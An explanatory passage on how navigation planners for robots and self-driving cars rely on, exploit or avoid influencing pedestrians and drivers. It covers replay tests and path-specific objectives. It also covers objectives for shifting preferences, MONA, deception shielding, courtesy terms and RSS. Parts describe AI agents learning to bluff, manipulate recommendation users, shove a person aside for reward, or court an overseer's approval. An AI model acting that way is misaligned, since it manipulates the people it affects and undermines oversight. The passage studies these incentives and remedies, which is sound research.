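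The researchers then tested HiCrowd in a science museum during a holiday. The robot crossed a busy area 20 times, both with and against the flow of visitors, often with about ten people around it. The researchers saw no collisions or freezing. For safety, a supervisor had to hold a handle on the robot whenever it drove itself, and visitors may have been making room for the supervisor.

### What replayed recordings can test

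The strongest evidence for HiCrowd comes from replayed recordings of real pedestrians, where a robot cannot succeed by getting people to move. Besides HiCrowd and the plain constant-velocity planner, Zhu and colleagues tested the collision-avoidance rule ORCA and two policies trained by reinforcement learning, SARL and CrowdAttn. SARL chooses the robot's movements directly from the positions and velocities of the people around it, while CrowdAttn also uses forecasts of where they will go. The table compares the replayed scenes with versions where simulated people reacted.

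| Planner | Success, people react | Success, replay | Collisions, replay | Time steps stationary, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 100% | 88% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Constant velocity, straight to goal | 98% | 76% | 9% | 5.6% |
| CrowdAttn | 100% | 55% | 44% | 0.5% |
| ORCA | 77% | 61% | 26% | 4.4% |
| SARL | 78% | 24% | 71% | 1.4% |

HiCrowd froze least, and it stood still no more often in replayed scenes, where people did not react to it, than in scenes where they did. A planner with a fixed forecast can therefore keep moving steadily even when people don't make way for it. HiCrowd hit people slightly more often than the plain planner did, so avoiding freezing made it somewhat less safe.

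The collision figures are probably too high for a robot that people notice, because someone who would have stepped aside or stopped walks straight into it in a replay. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is realistic for small robots, which people may overlook, and the small robot in Michigan had much the same problem.

Replays are even less informative about a robot's effect on other people. If the robot cuts in front of someone in a replay, that person doesn't brake, stumble or lose time, so the only signs of trouble are a collision or a near miss. A replay also can't reproduce a standoff where the robot and a person each wait for the other. Good replay results establish that a robot can navigate without influencing anyone, but not that it won't disrupt people who do respond to it.

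### Learned policies and people who yield

SARL's success rate fell from 78% to 24% when people stopped reacting, and CrowdAttn's fell from 100% to 55%. Unlike an influence-aware planner, neither policy predicts how people would respond to a candidate path. But a policy can come to rely on people yielding without explicitly predicting that they will.

A robot trained by reinforcement learning is likely to learn to rely on people yielding without modelling its influence on them. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal and loses 20 for a collision, and someone is in its way. Going round them is safe but slow, and earns 7 points after a time penalty. If the person yields with probability p, driving straight on earns 10p − 20(1 − p) points on average, which is more than 7 if p is above 90%. If simulated people yield 95% of the time, driving straight on earns an average of 8.5 points,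 so training favours it. If they yield only 70% of the time, it earns 1 point, and training favours the detour. The policy doesn't need to calculate p, because the rewards already reflect how often people yield.

Robotics researchers have presented implicit modelling of cooperation as an advantage. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* describes a policy that takes a laser scan, the robot's velocity and its goal, and outputs a new velocity. The policy doesn't forecast people's movements, yet the paper says it "naturally takes into account the coordination" between robot and human. *Frozone* also describes such policies as modelling cooperation implicitly, and uses one for collision avoidance. So a robot may still rely on people's cooperation even if it avoids freezing zones without assuming any.

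Navigation gets harder for any robot when nobody makes room, so the drop in SARL's success doesn't prove that it relies on people to do so. ORCA, which involves no learning, also did worse, and Zhu and colleagues had trained SARL in both kinds of scene. *TASC* also notes that many standard tests make the robot invisible to the simulated people. SARL's developers reported that it reached its goal every time in one such test with five people, so it can manage without help in a small crowd.

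Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*. They gave each simulated person a probability of responding to the robot when it was in view. Someone who didn't respond still avoided other people but ignored the robot. Their policy, H2INT, received people's positions but not their willingness to respond. Training began with an average response probability of 80%, which the researchers lowered in steps to zero as the policy improved. The table gives success rates with 20 people.

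| Average probability of responding | H2INT | SARL | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99% | 88% | 97% |
| 50% | 97% | 79% | 91% |
| 30% | 94% | 73% | 78% |
| 0% | 95% | 53% | 69% |

With 30 people and none responding to the robot, H2INT succeeded in 88% of runs and SARL in 45%. This suggests that gradually withdrawing people's cooperation during training can produce a policy that doesn't need it. H2INT also uses a different network from SARL, so the training schedule may explain only part of the gap. The last row comes from a separate set of tests, and two other policies did better there than at a 30% response rate, so small differences between rows mean little.

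Deleting the part of a robot's software that predicts people's responses may not stop the robot from steering them. A learned policy may have no such part, and if it has one, it may learn a substitute when retrained. *TASC* shows how this can happen with a different component. Its policy received everyone's position and velocity, along with an estimate of the time until it would collide with each person. When the researchers changed the estimate to "no threat" for everyone, the policy's success rate with ten people fell from 79% to 42%. But policies trained without the estimate succeeded in 72% of runs on average, because they could learn to judge the danger from the positions and velocities. A policy trained among people who yield could presumably learn to exploit their yielding in the same way, even without a model of it.

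A policy that rarely freezes may have learned to keep moving even when it risks hitting people. The one in *TASC* ran out of time in fewer than 0.5% of episodes, but its collision rate with pedestrians rose from 4.5% with five people to 17.4% with ten. Its reward function penalised a timeout as heavily as a collision and added a small bonus for moving forward, so waiting rarely increased the reward. The collisions were also partly due to how the simulated people moved, because they steered around the robot but never slowed down for it. In the episodes with ten people, the robot was in the person's field of view in 94% of collisions. Making the robot stop whenever a collision seemed less than two seconds away raised the collision rate to 31%, because people walked into it.

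Researchers can check whether a policy depends on influence by making the simulated people stop responding to the robot and measuring how far its performance drops. H2INT passes this test, but it reached its goal about a second sooner when 70% of people responded than when none did. It may have learned to get people to move, or it may have had more room because they moved anyway.

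## Removing the incentive to influence people

In the last stage of H2INT's training, none of the simulated people responded to the robot, so it could not gain reward by getting them to move. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more general form of this idea as a remedy for manipulation. The method scores each action as if some chosen part of the world had not reacted to it. The paper is mostly concerned with people's preferences and beliefs. If designers choose people's movements instead, the planner forecasts those movements as if nobody would react to it, so the merging car stays in its lane.

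### When a system has an incentive to control something

A causal influence diagram represents a decision as a graph, with nodes for the system's action, its reward, and whatever lies between them, and arrows from causes to effects.

A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can affect the variable and the variable affects the system's reward. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) gives the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He has this incentive over how green the grass is. He would also gain from controlling the weather, but he has no such incentive over it because his sprinkler doesn't affect it.

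To define the incentive precisely, they imagine that the system has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the expected reward, the incentive exists. In symbols, there is an incentive over X if

E[U_{X_a}] ≠ E[U]

for some action a. Here U is the total reward when the system acts as well as it can, and U_{X_a} is what the reward would be if X alone behaved as though the system had done a. With the invented rewards from the simplified merge, the car's best plan is to merge while the driver yields, which earns 10 points. If the driver alone behaved as though the car had stayed in its lane, they would hold their speed and the merge would cost 100 points. The two figures differ, so the car has an incentive to control the driver's speed.

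Carey, Langlois and colleagues proved in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that a diagram allows this kind of incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the action through the variable to the reward. Designers can therefore look for possible incentives without knowing how the software makes its decisions, but they can't tell from the diagram how strong an incentive is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes the incentive from intention, which depends on why the system chose its policy. But a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a chain passes through that outcome, so breaking the chain also rules out the intention.

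### Scoring an action as if nobody had reacted

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be delicate, because designers may have no defensible way to rank them in a reward function. A market price can also be delicate, since moving it on purpose may be illegal.

Their remedy leaves the reward function as it is. The designers pick a default action ā, estimate how the delicate state Z would develop after it, and score every candidate action a against that same development:

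score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

The action still has its ordinary effects on everything that isn't delicate. But Z follows the course it would have taken after ā, so no action can score higher by changing Z. This objective is path-specific because it counts only effects that reach the reward without passing through Z. The system still observes the real Z before each decision and can respond to it.

In the paper's toy example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way takes so long that it earns only 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent can barge the person into the river, which earns nothing by itself but opens the short way. An ordinary agent does this and collects the 10 points.

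Now suppose the person's position is delicate and the designers fix it at "on the path" when they score the agent's plans. The short way is then worth nothing even if the agent barges, so the agent always takes the long way round and earns 1 point. Farquhar and colleagues consider this low score correct because they assume the reward function leaves out some of what the designers care about. If the designers had known to subtract 11 points for barging, the ordinary agent would have scored −1 and the corrected agent would still have scored 1.

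The corrected agent still takes the short way if it happens to open. In another version, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time, so it occasionally pushes the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short way, and its average reward rises to 1.43.

To a robotics engineer, the corrected agent looks like a robot making a detour around someone in its way. The detour is obviously right when the only alternative is to push the person into a river. But the agent would also take the detour if it could say "excuse me" and the person would step onto the grass, which Trautman would call freezing. The calculation is the same, with "on the grass" in place of "in the river", because the objective treats a shove and a polite request alike when both work by changing where the person is.

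### The merging car

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on barging and on content recommendation. Applying it to a merge is an extrapolation from their formula, but a fairly direct one. Suppose the designers mark the other driver's motion as delicate and make staying in lane the default. The planner then scores every candidate path f_R against the motion that would follow if the car stayed where it was:

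score(f_R) = −∫ c(f_R, f) p(f | z, do(stay)) df

The forecast in this formula is fixed because it doesn't contain f_R. In the simplified merge, the driver holds their speed if the car stays, so the planner gives merging −100 points and staying 0. The car never merges, even though the driver would have yielded.

The method changes the gradient formula for influence-aware planning only by setting ∂u_H*/∂u_R, the driver's response to the car, to zero. The planner still counts collisions with the imputed driver, so the car does not drive into anyone the planner predicts will be there.

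Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate state would have evolved. Each closely resembles a type of forecast that robots already use.

| How designers set the delicate state | Equivalent forecast of the other driver |
|---|---|
| Policy baseline: what would happen if the system followed a trusted default policy | A fixed forecast based on one assumed way of driving the car |
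| State baseline: what a simple rule predicts from the current state | Constant velocity, if that is the rule |
| Fixed state: the current value | The static snapshot used by the dynamic window approach, if the value is a position |
| No correction: what happens under the system's own policy | A forecast that responds to the car's plan |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled if designers can simulate the whole system well enough. Fixing the current state works only if the delicate state changes little. Someone's preferences may change little during a short session, but the position of a car travelling at 15 m/s changes quickly.

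If the match holds, experiments with fixed forecasts also indicate how much mobility an agent loses under this remedy, and the loss varies widely. H2INT performed well among people who never responded to it, and INTERACT lost only a few points in lane changes with fixed forecasts. An agent with a path-specific objective would also benefit from replanning when people happen to move aside, just as the agent in the toy example takes the short way after an accident. But in traffic where every gap is too short, the car has to wait until someone happens to make room.

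### Choosing a different default

The car's behaviour depends on the default, so designers might choose a better one. With the invented forecasts for the merge, the imputed chance of a gap is 10% if the default is to stay in lane and 80% if it is to merge. A default policy that merges one time in ten gives 17%, the same as the ordinary fixed forecast, and one that merges nine times in ten gives 73%. A planner that needed more than a 50% chance of a gap would merge with the 73% and 80% defaults and stay in its lane with the other two.

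However, a merging default makes the planner expect a gap whatever the car does. In the drift example, the car moves a distance u towards the next lane, the driver eases off at a = u, and the car's reward is a − ½u². If the default drift is ū, the driver's imputed deceleration is ū for every plan, and the car's score becomes

ū − ½u²

This is highest at u = 0, whatever the value of ū. So if the default is to edge up to the line, the planner predicts that the driver will ease off at 1 m/s² and open a 25 m gap. But it keeps the car in the middle of its lane, where the driver has no reason to ease off. A second later the gap is still 17 m. The planner makes the same prediction again and may keep waiting for a gap that never opens.

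The car might also do something more dangerous and cut in at the last moment without edging over first. INTERACT had a milder version of this problem when it refined its paths without a penalty for straying from the original one. A more assertive default can therefore get the car moving, but the car then relies on cooperation that it has no incentive to bring about.

Staying in lane isn't a neutral default either. If the lane ends, the car eventually has to stop, and the drivers behind it have to stop or go round. At the airport, the cleaning robot affected the mother and her child at least as much by halting as it would have by carrying on.

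### Protecting beliefs or lasting traits

Designers could also mark less of the world as delicate. Manipulation usually involves what people believe or want, so designers might mark the driver's beliefs as delicate but not the driver's speed.

For an ordinary merge, this changes very little. The driver brakes because they see the car drifting and believe it is merging. If the planner scores the drift as though the driver still believed the car was staying in its lane, the forecast no longer includes the braking, and the car is stuck again. Oddly, the forecast could still include a following car's automatic braking, because that responds to radar and doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

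Removing the incentive to influence a driver's beliefs works only if the planner's model includes them. A model trained on recorded traffic may have no variable for beliefs. It learns that drivers tend to brake when a car drifts toward their lane, and removing the incentive doesn't change that pattern. The car still drifts to make the driver brake and then merges, influencing the driver's beliefs exactly as before.

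Armstrong and Gorman (2021) raise a related objection in *Counterfactual control incentives*, using an example from mobile games. A game matches a new player against a stronger opponent who carries a flashy, expensive sword. The new player loses, decides that the sword made the difference, and buys one. To remove the incentive for this trick, the designers have the matching program predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the swords had not changed. This works if the ranking is independent of everything else the player learns from the match. But if it is correlated with something that still counts towards the prediction, such as the player's knowledge of the game, the program can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the ranking. On the road, a driver's beliefs and speed are very closely correlated.

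A more promising choice is to protect only lasting traits and preferences, such as a driver's patience or general willingness to give way. The forecast then still includes the braking response, so the car can merge, but the car no longer has an incentive to make drivers more timid over the years so that merging gets easier. Farquhar and colleagues divided their recommendation example similarly, treating users' preferences as delicate but leaving the system free to build users' loyalty through good recommendations.

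This protects drivers from very little of what a single car is likely to do. A planner that looks 5 seconds ahead can't benefit from a change in someone's character. The risk is more realistic when a company trains one policy on millions of encounters with the same drivers. The car can still tailgate someone until they move over, or merge in front of them just to slow them down. Lazar and colleagues' example of slowing down until the driver behind gets impatient would be ruled out only if passing moods also counted as delicate.

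Farquhar and colleagues write that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical question. In traffic, the answer also determines whether the car can merge.

### Influence without an incentive

A path-specific objective removes a system's incentive to influence people, but the influence may continue. In the discussion below Armstrong and Gorman's post, one commenter describes a website that lines up five posts in a row. A user clicks on each cat post with a probability of 50%. They click on a first panda post with a probability of only 40%, but if they do, they grow fond of pandas and click on every panda post that follows. Five panda posts earn 2 clicks on average and five cat posts about 0.97, so an ordinary system shows pandas. A system that scores posts as though the user's opinions hadn't changed expects only 0.66 clicks from the pandas, so it shows cats. But if every available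 post changes the user's opinions, those opinions will change whichever posts the system chooses.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same in simulation. Their recommender chose among 10 types of article for 10 types of user. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users grew more interested in whatever the system showed them. At intervals, copies of the best-performing recommenders replaced the worst, which favoured recommenders that made their users' tastes more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Some drift remained, and some occurred even when the recommendations were completely random.

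The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because many things already influence people. A driver's motion is not stable in this sense, because a car that brakes or swerves without aiming to influence the driver behind it can still cause a crash.

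The objective even leaves some of that harm out of the planner's calculation. In the barging example, pushing the person into the river and then taking the long way round also earns 1 point, so the agent refrains from barging only because it has nothing to gain. Or suppose a car's reward function penalises any crash the car causes, and the car swerves, making the driver behind brake so hard that someone runs into them. An ordinary objective would count that crash. When the driver's motion is imputed, the calculation assumes they carry on as they would have after the default action, so it leaves out the crash. A courtesy term for delaying other people would also fail, because the imputed delay is the same for every plan.

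The scores are also hard to estimate in general. Farquhar and colleagues explain that for plans of more than one step, no experiment can establish the effects that a path-specific objective needs. In the merge, an experiment would require the driver to react to a car that stays in its lane while the reward came from the same car moving over. A planner can simulate this by giving the prediction model the default path and scoring other paths against the resulting prediction. Robots that forecast first and plan afterwards already do something very similar, so this limitation matters less for them than for a system that learns only from real users. For beliefs and preferences, designers also have to draw the causal diagram and find a way to observe what people believe and prefer.

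### When influence is the only way to gain

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games, one of which has the same structure as a merge with no gap.

In the easier game, one player is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. The other player sees that choice and decides whether to attack. The first player gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its strength, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. Its best policy is to defend every time, because the opponent then assumes it is strong and does not attack. When it is weak, this bluff earns 2 points, while retreating earns 1 because the opponent attacks. With a path-specific objective, training ignores any effect on the opponent's decision, so only the point for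 suitable behaviour remains and the player learns to be honest, defending when strong and retreating when weak.

In the other game, one player knows a number and sends a signal, and the other player bets on what the number is. The signaller earns points only through the bet. It usually does well if the bet is right, but one time in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong bet. A path-specific objective leaves out the signal's effect on the bet, which removes the incentive to mislead but also any incentive to tell the truth. All signals now earn the same, so the signaller learns nothing.

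A car that can reach its exit only if another driver makes room is in much the same position, and so is the robot facing three people in a corridor. The result differs slightly because the car's planner still predicts a collision if it merges, so it favors staying where it is rather than being indifferent.

Sahbane and colleagues tried an alternative called shielding. Training starts from a policy known to be safe and adopts a better one only if it passes a check for deception. By their definition, one player deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision and the other has a false belief that the first player does not share. The shielded player learned the best honest policy in both games.

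By that definition, an ordinary merge isn't deceptive. The car intends to make the driver slow down, but the driver correctly believes that the car is changing lanes. Merging in front of someone just to slow them down might count as deceptive, since the driver presumably believes that the car needs the lane. A shield against deception would therefore permit useful influence that a path-specific objective rules out. It would also permit coercion, because a driver who is forced to brake has no false beliefs about what is happening.

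Shielding is far from ready for use on roads. Sahbane and colleagues' games last one step, the other player's policy is fixed, and the check goes through every possible situation, which they acknowledge may be impractical for larger problems. The check also requires a prediction of how the other player will respond, so designers cannot leave that response out of the model.

### Objectives for people who change

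Path-specific objectives are one attempt to specify what a system should do when its actions may change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight such attempts. In the paper's model, a person's way of evaluating events is part of the world and can change from one step to the next. A system influences someone if their evaluations develop differently than they would have under an inaction policy, in which the system does nothing.

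In one example, a recommender can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At first, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes them, he rates the same content at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them loses 100 points on the first step, breaks even on the second, and is ahead from the third, even though the original Bob would never have wanted any of it.

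| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The one they would have had under inaction | Can still produce unwanted influence |
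| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each moment, one step ahead | Some influence pays off at once, and performance suffers |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each compared with inaction | Often permits only inaction |

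Carroll and colleagues classify Farquhar and colleagues' method as natural shifts reward and show that it can go wrong even when the default is estimated perfectly. For example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. If left alone, he would keep this ambition but never act on it. A system that judges by the preferences he would have had without its influence will push him into poetry and keep him there, because those preferences favor his being a poet.

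ParetoUD allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction, and then picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Inaction always passes this test, and in a merge it presumably means staying in lane. A driver who loses a second to let the car in is slightly worse off by any of their own evaluations, before or after, so ParetoUD would forbid the merge. The constrained objective would forbid it too if designers applied the constraint to the driver's motion. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their small, invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would.

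They also examine the common advice to keep a system short-sighted. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and makes slow influence less worthwhile. But it can also hide long-term harm. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses users' trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. A driving planner with a very short horizon would gain little from braking that takes 4 seconds to open a gap.

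In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to get the benefits of a short horizon without the short-sightedness. Their system optimises only its next step, but part of its reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later, made without seeing how the action turns out. The researchers prove that such a system has no incentive to control anything after the present step, though it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval. This could get the car moving in the merge. An overseer who understands traffic would approve of signalling and edging over, and the car would do so for the approval, with no incentive to make the driver brake several seconds later. The car still depends on the overseer being right that the driver will probably make room. The researchers also acknowledge that the system won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't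 understand.

### Allowing some influence

Some more recent work no longer aims for AI systems to have no influence on people. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They regard influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, so they want designers to govern it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also distinguishes legitimate changes in someone's moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. To tell them apart, designers need to understand what caused the change.

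Treating influence as a matter of degree also requires a way to measure it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser whose user follows its directions with probability ε and otherwise acts as they would have anyway. At ε = 0 the adviser has no effect, and at ε = 1 it effectively acts through the user. The same measure works for the merge. Starting to merge raises the chance of a gap from 10% to 80%, so ε is 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, but a planner with a fixed forecast assumes it is 0.

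Kanwal and Tran's proposal, which they present as a sketch, is to maximise an estimate of people's wellbeing subject to limits on how the system changes them. One limit concerns how people judge events afterwards:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, D is how dissatisfied they are when they look back, and ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the designers will accept. A driver who lost one second to a merging car might be faintly annoyed, while one who had to brake hard would be much more annoyed. A suitable ε_refl would allow only the first merge.

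If the limit is zero, the car is stuck in its lane again. With any higher limit, the planner can't tell which merges stay within the limit without predicting how the driver will respond to each one.

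## Modelling influence but limiting its use

A planner that predicts how a driver will respond to a merge can also estimate how much the merge will burden that driver. Designers can add a penalty for this burden to the car's objective, or they can cap the burden allowed in any merge. Adding a penalty doesn't work with a path-specific objective.

### A price on other people's trouble

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observe that selfishness was no problem for planners that simply kept out of people's way. Once planners began to predict people's responses, cars started cutting drivers off and inching forward to go first. Sun and colleagues kept the leader-follower method but changed what the car minimises:

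C_R = C_self + λ C_court

C_self covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and progress. The weight λ can be anything from zero upwards. C_court is the courtesy term, which measures how much worse off the car makes the other driver:

C_court = max{0, C_H − C_alt}

C_H is the driver's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is the lowest cost the driver could have had if the car had behaved in some other way. A driver who is already crawling behind a lorry has a high cost, but the car is penalised only for the cost it adds. It is not rewarded for making the driver better off than the alternative. Sun and colleagues base this on the finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

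They consider three alternatives: the car isn't there at all, the car does whatever suits the driver best, or the car carries on as it was. The choice of alternative can decide who goes first. In one simulation, a human wanted to turn right while the robot car approached from the left. Under the first two alternatives, the car slowed down to let the human go. Under the third, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the car made the human no worse off by driving on, and it went first.

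The third alternative also seems to have a loophole. Once a car has begun to push into a lane, the courtesy term compares its behaviour with that of a car that keeps pushing in, so completing the merge adds little to the term.

Sun and colleagues tested lane changes in a simulator built at one-tenth scale. When both cars started at 0.85 m/s, the selfish car merged just ahead of the human, who had to brake. As λ rose, the car left a larger gap and the human's inconvenience fell, until the human could keep a constant speed. When both cars started at 0.9 m/s, the selfish car accelerated and cut in, while the courteous car slowed down and merged behind. In a left turn across the human's path, the selfish car turned at once and made the human brake, while the courteous car waited in the middle of the junction until the human had passed.

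A courtesy term can also make a car obstruct somebody else. In another simulation, a blocked lane forced the robot car to use the oncoming lane, where the human was approaching, and a third car was waiting behind the robot car. With a high enough λ, the robot car backed up to hold the third car in place until the human had gone by, because its objective penalized inconvenience to the human but not to the third car.

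Human drivers seem to show some courtesy. Sun and colleagues fitted cost functions to 100 real lane changes on a Californian motorway and tested them on another 53. With a courtesy term, the planned paths were closer to what the drivers had done and left more room for the car behind. Designers could copy λ from human drivers, though Sun and colleagues doubt that human driving is necessarily the right standard.

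### How much courtesy stops a merge

We can see what λ does in the merge example by measuring both costs in seconds of delay. Letting the car in sets the driver behind back 16 m, or 1.07 seconds at 15 m/s. Suppose the gap behind that driver is long enough to merge into. The car can then drop back one place in the queue, which sets it back 22 m (a 17 m gap plus a 5 m car), or 1.47 seconds, and delays nobody else. The weighted delay is 1.07λ for going ahead and 1.47 for going behind, so the car goes ahead if λ is below about 1.4 and behind if it is higher.

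If every gap is 17 m, dropping back only brings the car alongside another driver, who would lose the same 1.07 seconds. The car can avoid delaying anyone only by waiting. A planner that looks 5 seconds ahead counts at most 5 seconds of waiting, so it waits whenever 1.07λ is more than 5 (λ above about 4.7). It makes the same comparison each time it replans, so the car waits indefinitely.

That threshold depends on the planning horizon as much as on courtesy. A 10-second horizon doubles it to about 9.4. A planner that correctly predicted another minute of dense traffic, and counted all of it, would wait only if λ were above 56.

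The result also depends on how many people's inconvenience is counted. If five drivers in a row each lose 1.07 seconds, the courtesy cost is 5.3λ. The planner with a 5-second horizon then waits even at λ = 1, where it weights each driver's time the same as its own. Sun and colleagues simulated lane changes with only one human driver, so there was always room behind that driver. They acknowledge that being courteous to everyone on a busy road is a harder problem.

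### A car with no goal of its own

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, let the planner value the human's success as well as the car's. It maximises

R_J = α R_R + (1 − α) R_H

where R_R is the robot car's reward, R_H is the human's, and α is a "selfishness factor" between 0 and 1. Each reward is high when that driver has reached the lane they want, and both are strongly negative after a collision.

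Twenty-one people drove a simulated car with a keyboard, viewing the road from above. The participant's car and the robot car started in adjacent lanes, and each had to move into the other's lane within 100 or 200 m. Participants did not know that software controlled the other car. The table shows how often each car failed to change lanes before the road ended.

| Selfishness factor α | Human failed | Robot car failed |
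|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

The wholly unselfish car failed more than half the time because its reward depended only on where the human ended up. Its own lane didn't affect its score, so it often had several equally good plans and switched between them. In one run, it steered towards its goal, turned back, and kept wandering after the human had finished merging. Humans also failed most often with this car and rated it the least considerate.

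A courtesy term avoids this particular failure because C_self stays in the objective no matter how large λ is. Among plans that inconvenience nobody, the car still chooses the one that gets it to its own lane.

The best results came at α = 0.6, where humans also merged significantly faster than with the fully selfish car. The failure rates are less conclusive because there were only about 54 trials per setting, so the difference between 2.1% and 6.7% is two or three failures.

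It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from consideration and how much from better prediction of the human. The planner assumes that the human is maximising the same joint reward, so changing α changes its forecast as well as its goal. At α = 1, it predicts that the human will help it reach its lane without caring about their own. Bansal and colleagues attribute the advantage of the 0.6 setting, even for the robot car, to a more accurate model of the human.

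### A cap on how hard others must brake

Courtesy terms and selfishness factors trade one person's time against another's. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed by the driverless-car company Mobileye, instead sets conditions that a car must meet regardless of any benefit from breaking them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as an interpretation of the legal duty of care.

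They considered the rule that a careful car should never affect other road users. Under that rule, a car could change lanes only if the gap was large enough for everyone else to carry on uninterrupted. They rejected the rule as over-cautious because the car would block traffic. Their objection is much the same as Trautman's objection to fixed forecasts.

RSS has five rules. A car must not hit someone from behind or cut in recklessly. It must treat right of way as "given, not taken", take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another. A car without priority may merge in front of one that has it if the other car can stop in time.

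Whether the other car can stop in time depends on a minimum distance:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The response time ρ is the longest the rear car may take to start braking, and a is the most it might accelerate before then. The rear car must then brake at a rate of at least b_min, and the front car might brake at a rate of up to b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

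Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b_min and 8 m/s² for b_max. With both cars at 15 m/s, the distance is 4.5 + 0.1 + 30.4 − 14.1, or about 21 m. The 0.3-second response time suits an automated car. If a human driver behind takes one second to respond, the distance becomes 15 + 1 + 36.1 − 14.1, or about 38 m.

In the merge example, the car therefore needs a gap of 64 m, with 21 m in front of it, 5 m for itself and 38 m behind it. The gaps are 17 m, so the traffic is breaking the rule before the car arrives. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* page compares the formula with the two-second rule that many human drivers learn. The traffic is breaking that rule too, because two seconds at 15 m/s is 30 m.

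The car can still signal and drift towards the line, as long as it keeps a safe sideways distance. Suppose the driver behind responds by slowing to 11 m/s over 4 seconds, as before. At that speed they need less room to stop, so the distance required behind the merging car falls from 38 m to 19 m, and the total falls to 45 m. But the gap has grown to only 25 m. The driver has to stay at 11 m/s for another 5 seconds before the merging car may move over, and by the time they are back up to speed, they have lost 2.4 seconds instead of 1.07. The cap protects the driver from a dangerous merge, but a driver who wants to let the car in loses more time. The required gap is much smaller in slow traffic, about 20 m at 5 m/s under the same assumptions.

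The values chosen for the formula determine how much influence the cap allows. Raising b_min from 4 to 6 m/s², which requires the driver behind to be ready to brake harder, reduces the required distance from 38 m to 26 m. The driver would need to brake that hard only if the merging car then made an emergency stop. An infinite b_max, by contrast, means treating every car in front as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics*, a 2021 paper that translates RSS into formal logic, describes the result as an obligation not to drive aggressively combined with permission to drive assertively. It notes that what counts as aggressive depends on what a society accepts.

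RSS also doesn't require the planner to predict how a driver will respond. Hasuo explains that each safety condition uses only present quantities, such as positions and speeds, and relies on assumptions about how responsible drivers behave for the rest. Slides published by NIST, the US standards institute, show RSS as a separate checker that tests each action an AI-based planner proposes. So it could also restrain a learned policy that has no explicit model of people but relies on them yielding.

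But the checker does not test the purpose of the car's actions. Lazar and colleagues' car, which slows down to make the driver behind impatient, breaks none of the five rules if it brakes gently and keeps its distance. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) also combines a safety limit with deliberate influence on other drivers. Its car tries to persuade a human driver at a junction to give way, while keeping the predicted chance of a collision at or below 2%.

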